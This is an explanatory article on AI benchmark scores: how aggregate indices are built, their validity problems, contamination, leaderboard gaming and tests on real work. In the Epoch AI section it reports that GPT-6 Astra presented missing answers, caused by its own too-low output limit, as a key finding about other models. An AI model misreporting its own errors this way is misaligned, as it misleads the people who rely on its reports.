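# Measuring AI with a single score: what proxy tests and aggregate benchmarks miss

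## What is a single capability score, and what does it stand in for?

A capability score is a number that summarizes how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs on a set of tests. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, customers compare them, and researchers and policymakers use them to follow the field. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write computer code or, with suitable tools, carry out tasks on a computer. People find out how good a model is at law or arithmetic by giving it problems, as schools do with pupils, because inspecting its internal numbers does not reveal this. Some of the statistics behind current AI scores come from educational testing.

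The practice of judging AI by benchmark scores is older than language models. In 1987 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a research funder within the US military, ran its first benchmark for turning speech into text, and the AI of the day did no better than simpler statistical methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), that result helped cause a 25-year slump in funding. Funding recovered after a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in 2012 on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images.

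### From an ability to a number

A *capability* is what a model can do in a kind of situation, such as preparing tax returns, not its result on a particular test. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, given to many models. AI researchers often report a benchmark result as though it were the capability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) objects that users and policymakers care about whether a system can do mathematics, and not really about how it does on any given mathematics benchmark. Its ability to file their taxes, price their insurance or teach their children depends on whether it can do mathematics.

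One could settle the matter by *direct evaluation*, which means observing the activity itself. The model would prepare real returns, and the accountants who would use them would judge the work. This is slow and expensive, and testers have to repeat it for every new model, so they mostly use a *proxy task*, which stands in for the activity and is usually cheaper to run and grade. A multiple-choice exam on tax law, for example, is a proxy for tax work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in plain language. About 41% used at least some tasks invented for the benchmark, such as a fictional conversation followed by questions about what each speaker believes.

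AI researchers have borrowed vocabulary from psychologists, who faced the same problem long ago because they can't observe personality traits directly either. The *construct* is the property that a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning or honesty. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. A model that does well on a reasoning test with high construct validity can in some sense reason, but if the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

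GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, illustrates the whole chain. According to Bean and colleagues, its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and its task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. It is scored by exact match, so an answer counts only if it agrees with the stored one. The last link is a claim about how well the model reasons, which holds only if every earlier link does. Exact match is by far the most common scoring rule, used for at least part of the scoring in 81% of the reviewed benchmarks, compared with 13% for human ratings. This helps explain why testers prefer questions with short, checkable answers.

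Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, put the computational part of this chain into one formula. For a model *m* and a benchmark *Q* consisting of items *q*:

EVALUATE(*m*, *Q*) = AGGREGATE { SCORE(*m*, *q*) : *q* in SELECT(*Q*) }

SELECT picks the items to use, SCORE grades the model's answer to each, and AGGREGATE turns the grades into one result. In the simplest case, ordinary accuracy, SELECT keeps every item, SCORE is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and AGGREGATE takes the mean, so a model with 150 right answers out of 200 gets 75%. Each of these choices can be made differently. Hofmann and colleagues propose a method in which SELECT gives harder items to stronger models, and AGGREGATE uses the difficulty of each item to estimate the model's underlying ability.

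The same formula applies to an *aggregate score*, one number computed from many tasks or many benchmarks. Somebody selects benchmarks instead of questions, puts their results on a common scale and combines them. But the formula takes *Q* as given. A person has already decided that these items will stand for reasoning, or for coding, and the calculation provides no way to check that decision.

### The kinds of single number

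The simplest capability score is the mean score on one benchmark, which is the accuracy when every answer is either right or wrong. For example, OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. These scores don't include the time needed per task, which in OpenAI's simulations was roughly 40 minutes for Astra and roughly 75 for Sol.

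A composite index averages several benchmarks, with weights that its makers choose. One current example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes comparisons. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%. The weights differ within categories. FrontierCode 2.0, in which models write changes to open-source software, has 15% of the total, while GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, has 5%. A gain of ten percentage points on FrontierCode therefore lifts the index by 1.5 points, and the same gain on GDP.pdf lifts it by half a point. These weights reflect a judgment about what matters, not an experimental result. Several of the components use a score called pass@1,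 which is the share of attempts that succeed the first time, averaged over any repeats. AA-Briefcase, the component with the most elaborate grading, produces a rating on an open-ended scale, so the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to fit it into the range from 0 to 1 before averaging.

Ratings of that open-ended sort come from comparisons between pairs. The best-known source is Arena, a website where a visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena's *FAQ* names the statistical method as the Bradley–Terry model and likens it to the Elo system that ranks chess players. Each model gets a strength *s*, and the probability that model A beats model B is

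P(A beats B) = σ(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. On the chess scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%. The rating reflects what the visitors who vote prefer, on the requests they happen to bring, and no answer key is used.

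*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, instead uses a *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes human experts. The remaining kind of score is the fitted index.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A weighted average compares models fairly only if they have all been run on the same tests, but old models were never run on the new tests and new models are rarely run on the easy old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, addresses this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which was inspired by *item response theory*, a family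 of statistical models that infer a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. Educational researchers developed the theory to compare students who had sat different exams. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as a single question.

The equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, which is the ECI itself, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function again. When capability equals difficulty the expected score is 50%. The slope α belongs to the benchmark and governs how fast scores climb around that halfway point. Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still behave quite differently. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4:

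| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar strength well, but only within a narrow range of ECI scores. Models outside that range score close to 0% or 100%.

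*C*, *D* and α are all unknown at the start. A computer estimates them for all models and benchmarks together by searching for the values that best reproduce the scores. It uses no other data, such as release dates or computing power. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is fewer than a fifth of the possible pairings. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41, and the current version of the fit also produces a range of plausible values for each model.

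The comparison is possible because some models are tested on both benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model X was tested only on the old benchmark and model Y only on the new one. Each scored 50%, so each model's capability equals the difficulty of its benchmark. A third model, Z, was tested on both and scored 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new. Since σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−2) is about 0.12, Z's capability is 20 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 20 points below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore 40 points harder than the old one, so Y is 40 points more capable than X.

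The example also shows how one inflated score can distort such a chain. If Z had seen some of the old questions in training and scored 95% instead of 88%, the estimated gap between X and Y would grow to about 49 points, even though neither X nor Y had changed. Such errors do less damage when many results overlap, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

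The scores cannot determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every *C* and every *D* leaves the differences unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Two points therefore have to be set by convention, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points on the index is the distance between those two models. On the raw scale of Ho and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood at 1.81, GPT-5 at 2.65 and another OpenAI model, o3, at 2.51. Converting the first two to 130 and 150 puts o3 at 146.7, and Epoch AI's later table, which uses more data, has it at 147.1.

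The equation gives each model only one *C*. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. It is a reasonable approximation to the extent that abilities rise and fall together. Where they do not, the index misleads predictably. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

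### Why people want one number

People usually use a single score because they have to choose a model. Dozens are available, each with its own page of results, and few buyers have time to test them all. Artificial Analysis presents its index as a synthesis for comparing models, but warns that it may not apply directly to every use.

Another reason is that models eventually score so high on individual tests that there is almost no room left to register a better model. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest versions of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The makers of a composite index respond by changing the tests. In a revision announced in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three evaluations, removed one and changed the weights. Scores from before and after such a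 revision are not directly comparable. A fitted index can keep the old tests and add harder ones, so its scores remain comparable over time. This lets Epoch AI report that the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature.

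Single scores also have a use in policy, because a rule that requires stronger safeguards above some level of capability needs a way to specify that level. According to the web notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced an index of this design, with both internal and public benchmarks, when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more powerful models.

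These uses place different requirements on a score. A buyer needs it to rank the models correctly for the buyer's own work. Anyone who cites a rate of 14 points a year also needs the distances between scores to be meaningful, which is a stronger and disputed requirement. A regulator needs the level of the score to correspond to something that happens outside the test.

### Two places where information is lost

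An accounting firm might choose between two models using a tax-law exam and a bookkeeping exercise. One model scores 90% on the exam and 50% on the exercise, and the other scores 70% on both. Both average 70%, so a firm that sees only the average cannot know that the first model is much better at law and much worse at bookkeeping. Aggregation, which combines many results into one, loses this information. That would happen even if both tests were perfect samples of the firm's work, but anyone who has the two scores can still see the difference.

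Now suppose that both tests supply complete documents, whereas real clients arrive with half their receipts missing. Part of the job is to notice what is missing and ask for it, but neither test gives the models a chance to do this. That information is lost at the proxy step, where a test task replaces the real activity. The scoring rule can lose more, for instance by giving credit for a correct total regardless of how well the client would have understood the explanation. Reweighting the scores or breaking them down further can't recover information that the results never contained. A third test with complete documents would make the average more stable, but the firm still wouldn't learn whether the models notice missing receipts.

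## Do test tasks measure the ability they are named after?

A tax test that supplies every document leaves out part of the job. A test can also require a skill that has little to do with the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists call the first problem *construct underrepresentation* and the second *construct-irrelevant variance*. Most complaints about AI benchmarks are about one of these two problems.

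The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students that AI developers also use as a benchmark, omits difficult arithmetic. Students take it without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out in their 2025 review that good results on such questions do not predict how a model will do with larger numbers, which language models handled badly at the time.

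Answer formats are a common reason that tests measure more than the intended ability. About 21% of the benchmarks in the review require structured answers, such as JSON, a notation that other programs can read. Suppose model A solves 90% of the math problems but gets the format right only 80% of the time, while model B solves 75% and always gets the format right. If the two kinds of error are independent, A scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and B scores 75%, so the model that is better at math ranks second.

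A tester can fix this by measuring formatting separately or by letting the models try again. Dividing A's 72% by 0.8 recovers the 90%. Neither fix works for the AIME, where somebody has to write new questions with larger numbers.

Many tests have both faults, and few measure only one ability. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites 2025 research that found individual benchmarks typically measure a mixture of abilities. Questions about everyday reasoning, for instance, usually require some everyday knowledge, so a wrong answer can come from poor reasoning or missing knowledge. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the knowledge on its own first and adjusting the score accordingly.

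### How benchmark authors deal with the problem

To find out how common these weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out off-topic papers. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445.

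One expert read each paper and filled in a questionnaire about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the paper's claims. A second expert sorted the answers into standard categories. The team reviewed 46 randomly chosen papers twice, and agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because this agreement is moderate, differences of a few percentage points in the results mean little.

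Most papers (78%) defined what they set out to measure. Roughly half of the definitions were contested, particularly those of alignment constructs such as harmlessness. In 61% of cases the authors described a composite of several abilities. About 80% of the papers reported subscores, which are separate results for parts of the test, such as its difficulty levels. Readers can therefore usually see more than the average, at least in the original paper.

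The statistics were much weaker, with only 16% of the papers using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. On a test of 200 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points may come down to which questions happened to be on the test.

About 53% of the papers gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Even an argument that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones counted as evidence. Only 23 papers compared their results with those from a more realistic setting, though the reviewers considered another 119 benchmarks already realistic. The reviewers judged that the papers' claims stayed within their own definitions in all but 18 cases. This suggests that much of the exaggeration happens later, when other people quote a score as though it were the capability.

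The review covers what authors reported, and a benchmark may be good even if its authors never defended it. It also leaves out tests that companies publish outside conferences, including many that appear in announcements of new models.

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, which they try out on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems:

| Recommendation | What it asks of benchmark authors | How GSM8K does |
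|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what the test covers and excludes, and measure its components separately | Clear scope, but reading comprehension and logical reasoning stay mixed |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for other skills and for answer formats | Its authors gave their own model a calculator, but did not build one into the benchmark |
| Construct a representative dataset | Sample from the whole range of possible tasks, and include variations | Diverse questions that people checked, but no reworded versions |
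| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what came from older tests and compare the results | Does not apply, since the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Check whether models have seen the questions, and keep some back | No questions held back, and models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Use statistical methods | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | Large sample, with standard deviations over several runs |
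| Conduct an error analysis | Find out why models fail, and whether the cause is the intended ability | None |
| Justify construct validity | Defend each step from the definition to the final claim | Explains how it differs from older problem sets, but not how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

Researchers have concluded that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they question its use as a test of logical reasoning.

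### How the set-up changes the score

Two testers can get different scores for the same model on the same questions. Epoch AI investigated why, starting with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Four widely used software packages each use a different prompt to present these questions to models. Their default temperatures, which control how random the model's word choices are, range from 0 to 1.

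Differences in set-up hardly matter for this simple test. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has so few questions that this spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied about as much.

The set-up matters more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps to complete a task on a computer. An agent needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands. Epoch AI found that the choice of scaffold affected results more than any other part of the test's design. The API through which the tester's program sends requests to the model can also affect results.

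| What changes | Benchmark and model | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss | 74% to 80%, not statistically significant |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | Up to 11% |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 15% |
| API | SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's models | Up to 3%, according to OpenAI |
| API | tau-bench, Minimax's model | 23 percentage points, according to Minimax |

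When a model's weights are downloadable, many companies can offer access to it, and its score can also depend on which one the tester uses. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and found that every model's score varied by provider, some more than others. It considers the provider the biggest source of variation in how testers access a model.

Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and others rejected requests because there were too many. One provider never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at the low, medium and high levels. The problems affected newer models most, which matters because testers are in a hurry to publish results for those models. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it doesn't normally do in its published results, so the effect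 on published scores should be smaller.

A cut-off answer is an error because the score then depends on the provider's equipment. The effect of a scaffold, the software around a model, is harder to classify. Nobody uses an agent without one, so part of that effect belongs in a measurement of the model and its software together. Epoch AI says a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but finding out the most that current AI can do requires the best available product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

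Developers can choose a test set-up that makes their models look better, but there is little sign that they do so on GPQA. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for leading models released between 2023 and 2025 with scores from its own runs, and most agreed closely. But GPQA is among the easiest tests to reproduce, and the result may not carry over to tests of agents.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

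SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark in the table above, was prepared with unusual care. It is based on SWE-bench, which dates from 2023 and takes each problem from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check whether the fix works and whether everything else still does.

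Some of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had experienced programmers examine 1,699 of the problems, with three people reviewing each. The 500 kept after this review became SWE-bench Verified. AI developers soon reported scores on it in almost every major release, and OpenAI used it to track progress under its safety framework.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test caused the slowdown. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

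In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution need not have. One problem involves changing pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so an otherwise correct solution fails if its function has a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things that weren't in the description. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two.

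These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that were difficult for o3. But about 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are faulty, and OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person, so a model that relied on skill alone could hardly score above roughly 84%. The leading models, at 80.9%, were already close to the point where better programming skill would not raise the score.

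A model can pass an unfair test if its training data included the answer. Both the problems and their solutions are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1.

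OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models had memorized, varying the approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix for one problem from a fragment of its description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the task and the solution from only a problem's identification number.

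This is *contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors do not cancel out. On a faulty problem, a model that reproduces the official fix from its training data passes, while a model that generates a different correct fix fails, so the comparison favours memorization. The audit establishes that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to each model's score.

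OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labeled "Flawed". SWE-bench Verified would have done well on most of the eight recommendations, because it used real tasks and experts had checked every one.

### Exams written for people

Many benchmarks borrow their questions from exams for students or professionals. When a person passes a medical exam, examiners can infer much more than the ability to answer its questions. The candidate has years of training, can recognize a patient in pain and probably won't make up a drug that doesn't exist. The exam can leave these things out because, in people, they tend to come with the knowledge it tests.

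Inferring ability from a human exam score may fail when the test-taker acquired the knowledge differently from people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object that these exams are calibrated on people and that the same score need not mean the same thing for a machine. The construct an exam measures may not apply to machines either. They want researchers to develop tests for AI from the start.

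One way to check whether an exam works the same way for people and models is to see whether they find the same questions hard. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarizes research finding that the order of difficulty for models can be much like the order for people. How closely the two match varies widely between subjects and between tests. Better models don't necessarily match people more closely, and in some comparisons smaller models matched them better than larger ones.

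Educational researchers developed a method for finding test questions that are unfair to some group of students. It compares test-takers from two groups who have the same overall ability. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues apply this method to people and chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. If 80% of the people at a given level answer a chart-reading question correctly but only 40% of the chatbots at that level do, the question shows *differential item functioning*. An exam with many such questions could give a person and a chatbot the same total score even though their abilities are quite different.

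The problem is worse for personality questionnaires, because they have no right answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analyzes the answers of 50 language models to 45 questionnaires that psychologists had validated on people. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models, which is more than one would expect from questionnaires that measure a wide range of human traits. A shared habit of answering, such as a preference for statements that sound agreeable, could produce that pattern. If so, the scores for separate traits would partly measure the same habit.

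People use personality questionnaires to compare AI systems and to support claims about how to govern them. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether these questionnaires apply to language models at all. They examine tests of the "Big Five", the standard set of broad personality traits such as extraversion, and ask whether the tests describe models appropriately and capture differences between them.

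Exams of knowledge and reasoning come closer to measuring the abilities they are named after. A correct answer to a chemistry question is correct however the model produced it. But chemists also need abilities that the exam doesn't measure, and finding out whether a model has them requires tests on real work.

### When developers aim at the score

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. A benchmark may be a fair sample of some ability when it is released. If customers and investors then use it to choose models, developers have a reason to raise the score in whatever way is easiest, which may not involve improving the ability.

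Training on the test questions is the crudest way to raise a score without improving the ability the test is named after. Developers can also train on similar material, so that a model gets good at that kind of question without having seen the actual ones. The same thing can happen unintentionally. Bean and colleagues note that when a field spends years trying to beat one benchmark, the techniques that survive are those that happen to suit it.

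Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, has no answer key that could leak, but its rating can still be manipulated. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues that documents in detail how developers systematically gamed the rating when the site was called Chatbot Arena.

Selection alone can inflate a rating based on votes. Suppose a developer could test ten equally good versions of a model on a voting site and publish only the one with the highest rating. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 15 points too high by luck. This advantage is small, equivalent to winning about 52% of the votes against an equal opponent, but leading models often have similar ratings. New votes after publication would gradually reduce it. If the ten versions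 really differ, picking the favorite is ordinary product testing and part of the gain is real, although it only shows that voters like that version more.

Gordienko and colleagues ask how much cheating it would take to top a leaderboard that combines many tests. They treat the leaderboard as an election in which each test is a voter that ranks the models. Training a model on the contents of one test is then like bribing one voter to rank that model first, and a leaderboard is weaker if a model needs fewer bribes to win.

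For a leaderboard that uses the ordinary average, the answer is the smallest number *k* for which

*G*<sub>1</sub> + *G*<sub>2</sub> + … + *G*<sub>k</sub> ≥ *m* × Δ

Here *m* is the number of tests, Δ is the gap between the model's average and the leader's, and the *G*s are the points the model could gain on each test, with the largest first. For example, a model that averages 70% on ten tests, against 76% for the leader, is 10 × 6 = 60 points behind in total. If its worst score is 40%, training on that one test can raise it to 100% and close the entire gap.

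This is harder under the *mean win rate*, which counts the share of models that a model equals or beats on each test and averages those shares. Overtaking a rival by 50 points then earns no more than overtaking it by one, so a spectacular gain on one test is of limited use. Gordienko and colleagues calculated the number of tests needed for every model on two well-known leaderboards. One covers the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, with 22 models. The other covers 24 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models. The medians were:

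| Rule for combining the tests | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority (level with or ahead of each rival on at least half the tests) | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

To come first on the MMLU leaderboard, a typical model would need to train on slightly more than a quarter of the subjects if models are ranked by mean score, and on more than three quarters if they are ranked by mean win rate. Models near the top would need far fewer. Five subjects would be enough for 14% of the models when ranked by mean score and 5% when ranked by mean win rate, though both figures are very uncertain because there are only 22 models.

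The calculation assumes that training on a test brings a perfect score and does no harm elsewhere. In practice, leaked questions may help only partly and may make the model worse at other things, so a real developer would probably have to train on more tests than the table indicates. The mean win rate also has its own drawback, because a model's score changes whenever other models join or leave the comparison. HELM, the project behind the MMLU results, originally used the mean win rate, but partly for this reason its developers chose the plain mean for a new leaderboard in 2025.

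## How well do benchmark scores predict real work?

Testing models directly on real work can show how well benchmark scores predict it. Epoch AI did this twice in late 2026, using tasks its own staff do. Readers can compare the results with the same models' scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of general capability.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The project grew out of an attempt by Anson Ho, one of the researchers behind the ECI, to automate Ho's own job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method, which is to choose tasks a person does regularly, test how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. The grading is subjective, but so is most judgment of office work. The models failed all of Ho's tasks, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

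In October, Epoch AI expanded this into a test of six leading models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

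In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored the models' work using rubrics, which list requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models, although its own limit had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from but produced a chart too crowded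 to read easily. A designer at Epoch AI given the same task made a simple one.

A score of 65% is still a failure, because the rubric describes what the work needs before anyone can use it. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements. A report on the pilot experiment could earn most of its points for working code and clear writing even if its main finding was false.

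The average also excludes a basic chart-making task. Epoch AI dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and the staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test useful but lowers the average.

Epoch AI tested six models again in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to check its own work would not have caught many of these faults.

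The November results differ most from the benchmarks in how they rank the two leading models:

| Model | Round | ECI | Average on Epoch AI's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 | 65% |

In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but no better at the work. In November, the two leaders had about the same ECI, but one met 17 percentage points more of the requirements. A manager at Epoch AI who chose between them by ECI would have done no better than choosing at random.

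One possible reason is that benchmark tasks usually state the goal explicitly. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. At Every, a 30-person company that tries new models on its own work, nobody who tested Astra switched back to it. Other users liked it, particularly for mathematics and other hard problems with a clear goal. These are impressions, but they fit the pattern in Epoch AI's tests, where the models had the most trouble with open-ended tasks.

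Epoch AI's October round had only 11 tasks, so a model that did 55 points better on one would gain five points on average. The tasks also represent the work of a single research organization, and other tests of professional work rank the same models differently. On Agents' Last Exam, which gives partial credit for multi-step assignments, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The comparison isn't quite even, because Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. OpenAI also says that Astra passed more than twice as many assignments as Fable on a legal benchmark where the work has to meet every requirement. A law firm and a research institute could therefore reasonably choose different models.

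### Partial credit and finished work

Many tests of office work report the average share of requirements that a model meets. This can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes. Suppose a task has *n* requirements and a model meets each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

average score = *p*, and probability of meeting every requirement = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

With ten requirements and *p* = 0.9, the average score is 90%, but the model produces fully acceptable work only 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 35% of the time. Longer lists make the difference larger:

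| Average score | Meets all of 10 requirements | Meets all of 20 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

Near the top of the scale, small gains in the average score can mean large gains in finished work. If a task has 20 requirements that must all be met, raising the average from 65% to 80% hardly changes how often the model completes the task, while raising it from 95% to 99% more than doubles the completion rate. An employer might therefore see little benefit from several years of rising scores, then a great deal within a few months.

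Real mistakes are rarely independent, and an average score doesn't show how they are distributed. A model that does nine tasks out of ten perfectly and gets nothing right on the tenth averages 90% and completes 90% of its tasks. A model that misses exactly one of ten requirements on every task also averages 90% but never completes a task. Averaging hides this difference, but graders can show it by publishing the share of fully completed tasks next to the average.

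AA-Briefcase, a component of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, gives models projects that would take several weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data exports. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

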